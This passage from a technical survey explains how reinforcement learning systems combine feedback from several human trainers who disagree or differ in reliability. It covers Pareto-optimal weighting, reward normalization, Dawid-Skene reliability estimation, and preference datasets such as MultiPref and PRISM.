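In the second world, the one-way door, nine states lie in a row with a door at each end. One trainer rewards the agent for going through the left door, and the other rewards it for going through the right. From either door, the agent can only follow a path back to state 5, the middle of the row. Its moves go the wrong way 10 percent of the time.

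Adding the rewards fails here even though both trainers used the same scale. Circling through the left door earns as much as circling through the right, so a program that maximizes the total can settle on one loop and never use the other. It would then satisfy one trainer fully and the other hardly at all.

Averaging the two trainers' ideal policies fails for a different reason. One trainer wants the agent to go left in every state between the doors and the other wants it to go right, so the averaged policy picks left or right with equal probability at every step. An agent that starts in the middle, four steps from either door, then needs 16 moves on average to reach one. An agent that picked one direction and kept to it would need four, not counting slips.

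Shelton's algorithm found a better policy. Both trainers spent most of their effort on state 5, where they disagree and the choice matters to both. The trainer who rewards the door on the right cares little about states further left, because they are far from that door. Likewise, the other trainer cares little about states further right. The agent picked a direction at random in state 5, went quickly round that loop, and picked again. With only one trainer present, it followed that trainer's ideal policy.

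The main technical weakness is the assumption that each trainer has a single best policy. Shelton gave the example of a delivery agent with one bit of memory, which could use 1 to mean "carrying cargo" and 0 to mean "empty", or the other way round. Both policies work perfectly, but one halfway between them is useless, and a model with one preferred policy can't represent that. The KL divergence also grows without limit as the agent's probability of choosing something the trainer wants even occasionally approaches zero, but a trainer who wants an occasional techno track would feel only limited disappointment at never hearing one.

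The programs that stood in for trainers in these worlds also rewarded every success and never got bored, unlike Cobot's users.

In his thesis, *Importance Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Objectives* (2001), Shelton developed another way to estimate returns, using importance sampling. It reuses old records, weighting each by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the old one. If the old policy picked jazz with probability 0.5 and the new one picks it with probability 0.8, an evening of three jazz tracks gets a weight of (0.8/0.5)³, or about 4.1. This gives an estimate for every policy without assuming that a trainer has only one favourite. Shelton proposed using it to change the balance between objectives as the agent runs.

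### People who expect different things

The agent in the cargo world could have made every receiver better off, so its policy was not Pareto-optimal. A policy is Pareto-optimal if any change that helps one person hurts another. A person's utility is a number for how good an outcome is for them, and it plays the same role here as a return. The economist John Harsanyi proved that when people agree about how the world works, a Pareto-optimal agent maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change.

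*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that this fails when people have different beliefs. In its example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both would choose this policy beforehand, but a robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. With a weight of r for Alice and 1 − r for Bob, it cuts the cake in half if r is between 1/3 and 2/3. Above that range Alice gets everything, and below it Bob does, whatever the colour. At r = 1/3 and r = 2/3 two options tie, but no way of breaking the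 tie gives both people an expected 27.

The weights therefore have to move. Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, the agent always chooses the action that maximizes:

w₁ × P₁(o | a) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o | a) × E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and P₁(o | a) is the probability, under the first person's beliefs, of everything the agent has observed so far, given the actions it took. E₁[U₁] is the first person's expected utility from the action under their own beliefs. The second half of the formula does the same for the other person. The agent thus uses Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for Alice, and it gives more weight to whoever predicted the observations better.

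In the cake example, suppose both weights start at 0.5. When the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.9 and 0.1. Alice's weight is now above 2/3, so she gets the cake. Critch and Russell describe this as settling a bet.

The shift can become extreme over time. Suppose Ana thinks Chloe will be at home on 70 percent of evenings, and Ben thinks 40 percent. After five evenings with Chloe at home, Ana's weight has grown by a factor of (0.7/0.4)⁵, or about 16, relative to Ben's. If their weights started equal, Ana now has 94 percent of the total and hears mostly jazz because she knew more about Chloe's plans.

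Whether this is desirable is debatable, since both people like the deal only because they disagree about the facts. The bet is better than half a cake for Alice only if the true chance of red is above 2/3, and for Bob only if it is below 1/3. An outsider who thought the colours equally likely would expect the bet to bring each of them 15, compared with 20 from sharing. "Pareto-optimal" here means only that neither person would object at the start, judging by their own beliefs.

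Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), a longer first version of the paper, Critch wrote that Alice might know Bob had seen something she hadn't, and should then revise her beliefs instead of betting against his. He called it unrealistic to ignore this possibility. He also pointed out that serving one person and ignoring the other is Pareto-optimal, so the result leaves the starting weights open. And a person who loses the bet may abandon the arrangement.

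The formula doesn't solve the problem of Ben's remote either. Doubling his utilities has the same effect as doubling his starting weight, so someone still has to decide how his scale compares with Ana's. The music player has another problem, because its plus and minus buttons don't record what anyone expects to happen. Desai, Critch and Russell later built a simple agent of this kind and studied its behavior in a simple environment in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

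### Leaving the weights until later

Multi-objective reinforcement learning, the field that studies agents with several rewards at once, has a way to postpone the decision about weights. The agent keeps the rewards separate and learns a good policy for every weighting in advance. Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, explained the idea with a guinea pig in a maze. The animal can reach one of four stashes, which contain hay and carrot in these amounts:

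| Stash | Hay | Carrot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Stash 1 is best if hay has a weight above 0.6, and stash 2 is best if carrot does. Stash 3 is best for everything in between, and stash 4 is never best. Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm finds every policy that is best for some weighting, so the agent can switch between them without relearning. But the extra computation grows exponentially with the number of rewards. They thought five or fewer would be manageable, which is enough for a shared room but not for Cobot's 254 trainers.

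Stash 4 still belongs to the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that no other outcome beats on every count, because no other stash has at least as much of both foods. But a creature that visits stash 3 three times for every visit to stash 1 gets an average of 0.7 hay and 0.45 carrot per visit, which is better than stash 4. Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, calls the smaller set that remains when such mixing is allowed the convex coverage set. A creature that could make only one trip, and needed 0.7 hay and some carrot, would still want stash 4.

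Newer systems avoid storing a separate policy for each weighting. According to Röpke, a common approach is to train a neural network on many weightings, giving it the weights as input along with the situation. Such a music player could respond immediately to a change of weights. Someone would still have to choose the weights, which would mean little until Ana's and Ben's rewards were on comparable scales.

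Another option is to score a policy by multiplying the trainers' returns. This product is called Nash welfare, and *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies it to the value each person gets from a policy. Doubling Ben's returns doubles the product for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. In the one-way door world, the product of the trainers' average returns is highest when the agent divides its time equally between the loops.

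But the product is sensitive to where each scale has its zero. Suppose Ana's return is the share of jazz, q, and Ben's is the share of techno, 1 − q. The product q(1 − q) is highest at an equal split. If Ben is generous and adds 1 to every reward, the product becomes q(2 − q), which is highest when the player plays only jazz, so Ben gets no techno because of his generosity. Most of the human trainers in the experiments with Tetris and the simulated car were generous in this way.

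One also has to decide whether to multiply the rewards before or after averaging them. If the player alternates between evenings of pure jazz and pure techno, the product for each evening is 0, but the product of the long-run averages is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) recommends scoring each run separately when a single run is what matters, and scoring the averages when the agent repeats the policy and the rewards accumulate. The averages are probably fine for housemates, but they aren't for three strangers on one train journey.

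### Ranks and separate normalization

Alamdari and colleagues avoid the need for a common scale by using ranks. For each trainer, a policy's score is the share of all possible policies that the trainer likes less. Their version of the Borda count, a voting rule based on ranks, picks the policy with the highest total score. Their max-quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest score from any trainer is highest. They prove that there is always a policy that every trainer prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of all possible policies.

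They compared these rules in a simulation with five warehouses, where an inspector could visit at most one at a time. Simulated people lost reward when something went wrong at a warehouse they cared about. The researchers gave them different reward scales, and with five people, one person's penalties could be 20 times another's. The table below gives results for five people who each cared about a different warehouse. The Gini index measures inequality, so lower is better. Nash welfare is here the geometric mean of the rescaled returns, so higher is better.

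| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.439 | 0.050 |
| Best result for the worst-off person | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 |

The rule that maximized the total gave almost no weight to one person. The rule that maximized the return of the worst-off person also did badly, because returns on unequal scales don't show who is worst off. These results are good evidence that unequal scales cause problems. They are weaker evidence for using ranks, since the comparison left out the obvious alternative of rescaling each person's returns to run from 0 to 1 and adding them.

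A policy's rank also depends on how the designer lists the options. Suppose a music player offers jazz and techno, Ana wants only jazz, and Ben wants only techno. The max-quantile rule plays each half the time. If the designer instead lists three kinds of techno separately, and Ben likes them all equally, most possible policies play mostly techno. A policy that plays jazz half the time then beats 87.5 percent of all policies for Ana but only 12.5 percent for Ben. To make these percentages equal, the rule cuts jazz to about 21 percent of the time.

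The same question of scale comes up in training language models. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The simplest way to handle several rewards is to add them before this step. *Decomposer* (2026) warns that rewards with a large spread can then dominate. *LightningRL* (2026) describes a case in which a reward of −1 or 1 for accuracy overwhelmed a more finely graded reward for speed. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that answers with the same total get the same update, even if their separate rewards differ.

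*GDPO* (2026) reverses the order by normalizing each reward within the group before adding them. *MO-GRPO* (2025) also normalizes the objectives to avoid an imbalance of scale. For example, suppose Ana rewards four tracks with +1, +1, −1 and −1, and Ben rewards them with −2, +2, −2 and +2. Adding first gives −1, 3, −3 and 1, so the track that only Ben likes beats the track that only Ana likes. Normalizing first turns Ben's rewards into −1, +1, −1 and +1. The totals are then 0, 2, −2 and 0, so those two tracks tie.

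Developers designed these methods to balance goals such as accuracy and speed, not the preferences of people who disagree. When a person's ratings barely vary, dividing by their spread can exaggerate meaningless differences. If Chloe has no opinion on the four tracks, and her ratings of 0.51, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50 differ only because her thumb slipped on the dial, normalization turns them into +1, −1, +1 and −1, and her slips count as much as Ben's love of techno.

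## Estimating how reliable each trainer is

Chloe's rating should count for less when her thumb slips on the dial, but to discount it the player needs an estimate of how often she slips. Researchers have several ways to estimate this, and they make the most sense when a question has a right answer. Suppose the housemates agree to play only instrumental music while Chloe reads. A track is then good if it has no singing and bad if it does, whatever anyone thinks of the tune. The housemates' ratings can still differ, because people don't always listen closely.

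### Why one careful trainer can outvote two

Ana says a track is good, while Ben and Chloe say it is bad. Ana has a consistency of 0.9, meaning that 90 percent of her verdicts are correct, and Ben and Chloe have 0.6 each. If the track is good, then Ana is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is bad, Ana is wrong and the other two are right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If good and bad tracks are equally common, this gives:

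P(good) = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

Now a visitor, Dan, also says the track is bad. Dan has a consistency of 0.2, perhaps because he has mixed up the buttons. He calls 80 percent of good tracks "bad" but only 20 percent of bad ones, so his verdict is evidence that the track is good. The two products become 0.1152 and 0.0072, and the probability of "good" rises to 0.94.

Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into a weighted vote, in which each trainer's weight is:

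weight = ln(C / (1 − C))

Ana's weight is 2.20, Ben's and Chloe's are 0.41 each, and Dan's is −1.39. Someone who guesses at random has a weight of 0. Outvoting Ana would take six people like Ben. With only the three housemates in the room, the rule always follows Ana and is right 90 percent of the time, while a simple majority vote is right 79 percent of the time.

The calculation depends on the right values of C. If the player believed Dan's consistency was 0.8, Dan's verdict would lower the probability of "good" to 0.5. The calculation also assumes that the trainers' mistakes are independent.

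### Learning reliability without the answers

The player has no record of which tracks contain singing, so it can't count each person's mistakes, but it can measure how often two people agree. With the reliabilities above, Ana agrees with Ben on 58 percent of tracks and with Chloe on 58 percent, while Ben and Chloe agree on only 52 percent. Ana agrees more with each of the others than they do with each other, which suggests that she is the most reliable.

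This clue is enough to recover the exact values. If two trainers make independent mistakes, then:

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2C₁ − 1)(2C₂ − 1)

The left side is 0.16 for each pair that includes Ana and 0.04 for Ben and Chloe. So (2C − 1)² for Ana is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which makes her C equal to 0.9. But this method needs a lot of data when trainers are weak. After 100 tracks, an agreement rate has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points, so the player couldn't yet distinguish Ben and Chloe's 52 percent agreement from chance.

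The same three agreement rates would also result if Ana's consistency were 0.1 and the others' were 0.4. Agreement alone can't show whether the trainers are mostly right or mostly wrong, so the designer has to assume one or the other. Designers normally assume that most trainers do better than chance.

The standard procedure is older than any of the systems in this report's subject. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published it in 1979, and it alternates between two estimates:

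1. Guess the right answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as true and count how often each trainer matches them.
3. Use these reliabilities to calculate a new probability for each answer, as in the example with Ana.
4. Recalculate the reliabilities, counting each possible answer in proportion to its probability, and repeat until the numbers settle.

In the housemates' case, the majority vote first gives Ana a reliability of 0.82 and the other two 0.76 each. When Ana disagrees with both of them about a track, the player then calculates a 0.31 probability that she is right. This probability rises to 0.41 in the next round and passes 0.5 in the sixth, so the player starts to favor her feedback over theirs. With enough tracks, the reliability estimates end up at 0.9 for Ana and 0.6 for each of the others.

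Dawid and Skene's full version gives each trainer a table, called a confusion matrix, of the probability of each answer for each possible truth. The table distinguishes Ben, who misses quiet singing but never reports singing that isn't there, from a trainer who makes both kinds of error. Each round of the procedure fits the recorded answers at least as well as the last, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is only locally the best. Huang, Zong and colleagues note this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), where they apply the procedure to language models.

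### Checking trainers against the task

A learning agent may also have evidence from the task's own reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) uses this reward to extend Advise, the method that treats one trainer's feedback as evidence about which action is right. Advise requires C, the trainer's reliability, to be known in advance. The extended version estimates C for each trainer and multiplies the trainers' evidence together.

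For each action, the program combines what it has learned from playing with what the trainer has pressed, and calculates the probability that the action is the best one. If that probability is P, its next estimate of the trainer's consistency on that action is:

C = (P × pluses + (1 − P) × minuses) / (pluses + minuses)

Suppose Ben has given an action eight pluses and two minuses, and P is 0.7. The estimate of Ben's reliability is then (8 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3)/10 = 0.62. The program recalculates P with this value, repeats the two steps, and averages the results over the situations it meets, giving more weight to estimates based on more feedback. Each update also slightly reduces the weight of older evidence, so the estimate can follow a trainer who becomes more careful or more tired.

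The researchers tested this on a small Pac-Man board with eight simulated trainers. They had a program learn the game, then made the trainers as copies that reported its judgment correctly with probabilities spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer responded 20 percent of the time. The estimates converged on the true values, and the agent learned faster than it did without feedback or with C fixed at 0.8 for every trainer.

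In separate runs with one simulated trainer, a trainer with a consistency (C) of 0.2 was about as useful as one with a consistency of 0.8. Both values are 0.3 away from 0.5, where feedback is random, and the program had learned to reverse the less accurate trainer's verdicts. When Yamagata and colleagues fixed C at 0.8 instead of estimating it, learning suffered severely if that value was wrong.

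The game's score makes this possible even with a single trainer, when there are no others to compare with. But early in training the agent knows little about the game, so its estimate of the trainer's reliability is poor. The simulated trainers also judged actions by the same score that the agent was trying to maximize. A person who enjoyed watching Pac-Man escape from ghosts and didn't care about the pellets would get a low C for reasons unrelated to care or skill.

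### MTIRL: trust that grows with evidence

Many tasks give no useful reward until the end, or none at all. MTIRL, the system that merges several trainers' good-or-bad verdicts, has to rely on the trainers alone. It begins by giving everyone a trust of 0.5, then updates it:

trust = (evidence for + 1) / (evidence for + evidence against + 2)

A trainer with eight points of evidence for and two against has a trust of 9/12, or 0.75. Agreeing with the system's combined verdict adds points for the trainer, disagreeing adds points against, and a more confident verdict adds more of either. If the combined probabilities are 0.8 for "good" and 0.2 for "bad", each trainer who said "good" gets 0.6 points for, and each trainer who said "bad" gets 0.6 points against.

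This is circular, because the system uses its trust in the trainers to reach a verdict and then updates that trust from the verdict. Early mistakes could make it favour the wrong people. To limit this, Guo and colleagues mix the Bayesian probability with a more cautious weighted vote that adds up trust. In the vote, Ana's 0.9 is less than Ben and Chloe's combined 1.2, so "good" gets 0.43 instead of 0.8. The vote has most influence while the system has little evidence about the trainers, and the Bayesian probability dominates as evidence accumulates.

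Their first experiment used 50 simulated trainers and 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with each trainer answering 10 percent of them. The researchers varied the trainers' average reliability from 0.51 to 1 and how much their reliability differed, and ran each combination 100 times. The mixture was the most accurate rule in almost every combination. When all trainers were equally reliable, there were no differences to learn, and voting did slightly better if their reliability was below 0.75. The mixture's advantage was often small, since only 487 of 900 statistical comparisons with the other rules were significant.

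MTIRL also has a review model, which determines when to query the trainers again. The system stores the verdict on each action so that it doesn't have to query them every time the agent repeats an action. When an action comes up again, the system recalculates the verdict with its latest trust values. If its confidence in the result is 0.6, it queries the trainers again with a probability of 0.4.

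Guo and colleagues tested this with five simulated trainers in a grid of 100 squares, some of them cliffs. When the trainers' average reliability was between 0.55 and 0.9, the agent learned a better policy with reviews than it did without them or with trainers judging every move. Judging every move also took about ten times as many queries. Without reviews, an early mistake could leave the agent walking in circles, and training took almost twice as many steps when average reliability was below 0.8.

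When the trainers' reliability averaged 0.7, the reviewed system got about 90 percent of the way to the best policy, compared with about 70 percent for a single trainer. These results depend on Guo and colleagues' stated assumption that more than half of the trainers do better than the base rate. If most of the five trainers had been systematically wrong about cliffs, the system would have rated the others as unreliable.

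### Weighting a crowd's comparisons

The same reasoning works for preference comparisons. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses the spectral meta-learner, a weighting rule that Fabio Parisi and colleagues had published ten years earlier. The rule records a choice of option A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then tabulates how strongly each pair of trainers' answers vary together (the covariance matrix). It gives each trainer one weight, choosing the weights whose products best reproduce the table. These weights form the matrix's lead eigenvector. The crowd's answer is the option with the larger weighted total.

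In a large crowd, each weight is roughly proportional to 2C − 1, the quantity estimated from the housemates' agreement rates. The calculation takes a few lines of code and has no settings to tune.

All the trainers in the study were programs. Chhan and colleagues gave them error rates mostly between 15 and 40 percent, because an earlier study had found rates of 12 to 37 percent among people. They generated 100 random crowds of each size, with 7, 11 or 15 trainers, to judge the movements of a simulated walking robot. The weighted answer had fewer errors than the majority vote in about 90 percent of crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. It also beat the best individual trainer in nearly all crowds. The improvement was larger when the trainers differed more in reliability.

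Next, the researchers trained agents on three movement tasks. For one crowd of 15, weighting removed about 4 points of error. Agents trained with weighting then earned higher returns than those trained with majority voting, and on two of the tasks they did nearly as well as with error-free answers. Weighting made little difference with a crowd for which the two methods were about equally accurate. A small improvement in the labels may matter more than it seems, because each round of learning affects the behaviour that the crowd judges next.

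The method requires every trainer to answer every question, which seriously limits its use in public systems. Most of Cobot's trainers gave so little feedback that any two of them would have judged few of the same actions, if any.

### Whom to follow, and where

A single reliability score for each trainer also hides differences between situations. Ana may be excellent at spotting singing in jazz but miss a quiet choir in film music. In *Two-level Q-learning*, Li, Wei and Kudenko (2019) had an agent learn which expert to follow in each situation. The experts gave demonstrations, so the agent used the task's reward to learn whose advice had worked.

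The agent keeps two tables. One estimates the return from each action in each situation, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The other gives each expert a value in each situation, and counts the agent itself as an expert. At each step the agent usually follows the expert with the highest value. It observes the result, updates the value of the action, and gives the new value to every expert who suggested that action. The agent's own entry is always the value of the best action it knows, so it can stop following the other experts once it has learned enough.

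One test used a maze with three regions and three simulated experts. Each expert chose the best move 90 percent of the time in one region and moved at random in the other two. In another test, an agent had to visit flags of three colours, and each simulated expert went only for flags of its own colour. With two levels, the agent learned faster than it did without advice or with an existing method that settled conflicts by a weighted random choice. It also did better with three experts than with one or two, even though more experts meant more contradictions.

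For the video game Pong, Li and colleagues trained one neural network to imitate a real person and another to imitate a rule-based program. The person and the program played very differently, with average scores of −2 and −13. The two-level agent again did best. But the person had finished playing before the agent began to learn, so the test did not show how a live trainer would react to losing influence.

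In the flag experiment, the experts disagreed about where to go, not just how to get there. The agent could still satisfy all three because its task was to visit every flag, in any order of colours. A music player has no such final reward to show that everyone's wishes are parts of one larger goal.

Apart from the Pong player, all the trainers in these four studies were simulated. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* says that researchers generally rely on simulated trainers because collecting judgments from people takes effort. Simulation lets researchers compare a trainer's estimated reliability with the true one, which they could never do with Ana. But the simulated trainers made mistakes in the way the methods assumed, so good results were likely.

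### Reliability in language models

Language models learn from real people's comparisons. The simplest way to allow for differences in reliability is to add one number to the Bradley-Terry formula, as in several studies that Liu and colleagues review:

P(trainer prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here β measures how closely the trainer follows the underlying scores. If A's score is higher by 1, a trainer with β = 2 picks A about 88 percent of the time, and a trainer with β = 0.5 does so about 62 percent of the time. With β = 0, the choice is random. Doubling every β and halving every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so β is meaningful only for comparing trainers with each other.

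Liu and colleagues object that one β for all topics is too restrictive, because a trainer may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not others. Some newer models let β vary with the type of prompt, and others predict it from information about the trainer, such as their background.

An estimate of β can also guide the choice of whom to ask, which matters when every answer costs money. Under this formula, the information that one answer gives about the difference between two scores is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the trainer picks A. When the scores are equal, one answer from the trainer with β = 2 gives as much information as 16 answers from the trainer with β = 0.5.

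For a score difference of 3, however, the careless trainer's answer is almost four times as informative. The careful trainer will nearly always pick A, so that answer adds little, while the careless trainer's occasional slips help to show how large the difference is. This result depends on the formula, and a real person's slips may have nothing to do with the difference in quality. Still, it shows why some of the methods in Liu and colleagues' survey choose the comparison and the trainer together.

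### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues published Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which applies Dawid and Skene's procedure to real preference data. Existing training methods usually turn a vote of three to two into the same label as a vote of five to zero. RGPO changes both the label and how much the model learns from it.

It first estimates a confusion matrix for each trainer, with three possible answers: A is better, B is better, or they tie. The average probability of a correct answer becomes the trainer's reliability score. RGPO then drops the comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie. For the rest, it measures how strongly the reliable trainers agree:

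agreement = 1 − H

H is the base-2 entropy of the reliability-weighted vote. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote is evenly split. If five equally reliable trainers vote three to two, the agreement is about 0.03. Another formula converts agreement into a training weight of at least 0.5, so even a contested comparison has at least half of its possible influence.

Huang and colleagues used two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, some of them experts in the subject. HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons but doesn't identify who made them, so the researchers treated each judgment's position in the record, from first to sixth, as if it identified a person. They found that judgments in different positions followed different patterns. But if several people's answers share a position, the score for that position doesn't describe any one person.

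The researchers then trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using three standard methods with and without RGPO. Of 36 benchmark scores, 32 rose with RGPO, mostly by modest amounts, and 15 of these rises were statistically significant. The largest rise was on HelpSteer2, with a training method that had done very badly there without RGPO. RGPO raised one model's win rate from 12.3 to 25.6 percent, which was still below the 31.6 percent the model had scored before this training.

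To find out which part helped, they removed the parts one at a time. They did this for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows win rates against older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, the first of which corrects for the advantage of long answers.

| Treatment of the comparisons | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
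|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Equal counting, least confident answers removed | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Both parts of RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain came from the reliability estimates. But these estimates also raised the share of comparisons counted as ties from 12 to 29 percent, which left the model less data to learn from. The model may have improved partly because it no longer learned from comparisons with close votes. Removing the answers trainers had marked as least confident gave some of the same benefit. A stricter test would remove as many comparisons as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest votes.

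Reliability scores on MultiPref averaged 0.65, and most lay between 0.5 and 0.8. A few people scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of them had judged very few comparisons, so dismissing the lowest-scoring trainers would mainly remove newcomers.

### Errors that don't cancel

Averaging doesn't remove errors when careless people tend to err in the same direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found this pattern in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a prompt is.

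They measured whether people agreed with themselves, which is different from C, the probability of being correct. They found 673 pairs of similar prompts in which the same person had rated both, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 36 percent of the pairs were inconsistent. One person gave 100 to a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, then gave 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

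People who were less consistent than the median rated harm about 13 points lower than the others, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing highly inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Averaging the two halves equally would give a harm rating about 6.5 points below that of the more consistent half.

It isn't clear that the consistent people were right. The scale could explain part of the correlation, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room for a gap of 15 points. In that case, filtering for consistency would also favour strict people over lenient ones, and strictness about harm is partly a matter of values. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

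They also found no easy way to identify inconsistent people in advance. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural information explained little or none of the variation in consistency. Inconsistency was also common, with the typical person in PRISM contradicting themselves on more than half of the similar pairs they had rated.

Dawid and Skene's procedure can correct a bias if only some trainers have it. A lenient trainer among strict ones would get a confusion matrix with many harmful prompts marked harmless, so the procedure would give little weight to that trainer's "harmless" labels. If most trainers are lenient, the procedure treats their lenient labels as the truth and counts the strict minority's answers as mistakes when they disagree.

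### When a different taste looks like error

Suppose the housemates drop their rule about singing, and the player goes back to asking whether a track is good. Ana and Ben both love jazz, and Chloe hates it. All three report their tastes correctly 90 percent of the time. Chloe usually contradicts the other two, so the player estimates a consistency of 0.9 for Ana and Ben and 0.1 for Chloe.

When a jazz record comes on, Ana and Ben press plus, so the odds that the record is good are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1. Then Chloe presses minus. Because her consistency is 0.1, her minus counts as evidence in favour of the record and raises the odds to 729 to 1. Reversing Dan's presses was useful because he had mixed up the buttons, but Chloe meant her minus as a complaint, so reversing it is a mistake.

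Chhan and colleagues created a similar conflict with a simulated hopping robot. Eleven of their 15 simulated trainers preferred it to move forward quickly, and four preferred it to jump high. Early in training, a weight of about zero separated the majority above from the minority below. A negative weight reverses a trainer's choices, so a vote for the higher jump could count against it.

The same weights can be used to detect a minority. In a crowd of 150 simulated trainers, 40 of whom preferred high jumps, a standard clustering method separated the groups fairly well. Combining the answers within each group then produced labels that were wrong about 1 percent of the time for the minority and never for the majority. An agent could therefore learn a separate reward for each group.

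But the split disappeared later in training. By then the robot's better attempts were both faster and higher, so both groups chose the same ones and all the trainers' weights looked alike, even though no trainer had changed goals. When a set of comparisons shows no minority, it may just lack the options that trainers would disagree about.

Even a clear split between trainers doesn't show why they disagree. Parisi and colleagues originally treated a group that consistently opposed the majority as a "cartel" trying to steer the result. Chhan and colleagues redefine the cartel as a minority that may have different goals, but they use the same mathematics and the numbers are the same in both cases. Huang and colleagues say that their "latent true preference" isn't meant to force a single correct answer on everyone, but their procedure still gives a low reliability score to a person who consistently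 prefers something else.

Asking Chloe about the same record again a few weeks later helps show whether she contradicts herself. Her low agreement with Ana and Ben is a reason to reduce her weight only if she does.

Repeating questions can't show whether trainers disagree because their tastes differ or because they read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can apply their own reading perfectly consistently. Repeating questions also can't distinguish Chloe from Dan, who has the buttons mixed up but still answers consistently. Someone would have to ask the trainers what they meant.

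Yamagata and colleagues suggest using reliability estimates to alert the people who manage the system to possible problems. A low estimate might mean that a trainer needs better instructions, or that the designers gave the agent a reward that doesn't match what the trainer wants. In the second case, the designers should change the reward rather than the trainer's weight.

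## When trainers want different things

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all press the right buttons at the right time, and each gives the same answers when the music player asks again a month later, but they disagree about jazz. Estimating their reliability can't resolve this, because nobody has made a mistake. If the designers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model, they are deciding whose wishes the player will follow, perhaps without noticing.

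### How often trainers disagree

People who train language models often disagree. In the bachelor's thesis *The Human Factor*, Páez Franco (2024) cites two figures from early chatbot training. OpenAI's trainers agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on as few as 63 percent. Two people choosing at random would agree on 50 percent.

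An agreement rate doesn't show why people disagree. If all trainers held the same view but each made mistakes on 16 percent of comparisons, two of them would agree about 73 percent of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). They would agree just as often if nobody made mistakes but opinion split 84 to 16 on every question.

Repeating a question, as with Chloe's record, shows whether a trainer is making mistakes or has a settled opinion. A trainer who slips 16 percent of the time contradicts themselves on 27 percent of repeated questions, while one with a settled opinion always gives the same answer.

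People also contradict themselves because they have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, where someone rated the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They attributed 25 cases to the lack of any real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to failures of the task, and one to a real opinion that hadn't settled. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

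The researchers would exclude or discount answers that reflect no real opinion, and keep real disagreements. But they sorted the cases partly by topic, and put every contradiction about generic content, such as a greeting, in the "no real opinion" group. The 25 cases therefore depend on the researchers' definition as well as the raters' opinions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that one person may judge differently under different working conditions, which a designer could mistake for a difference between people.

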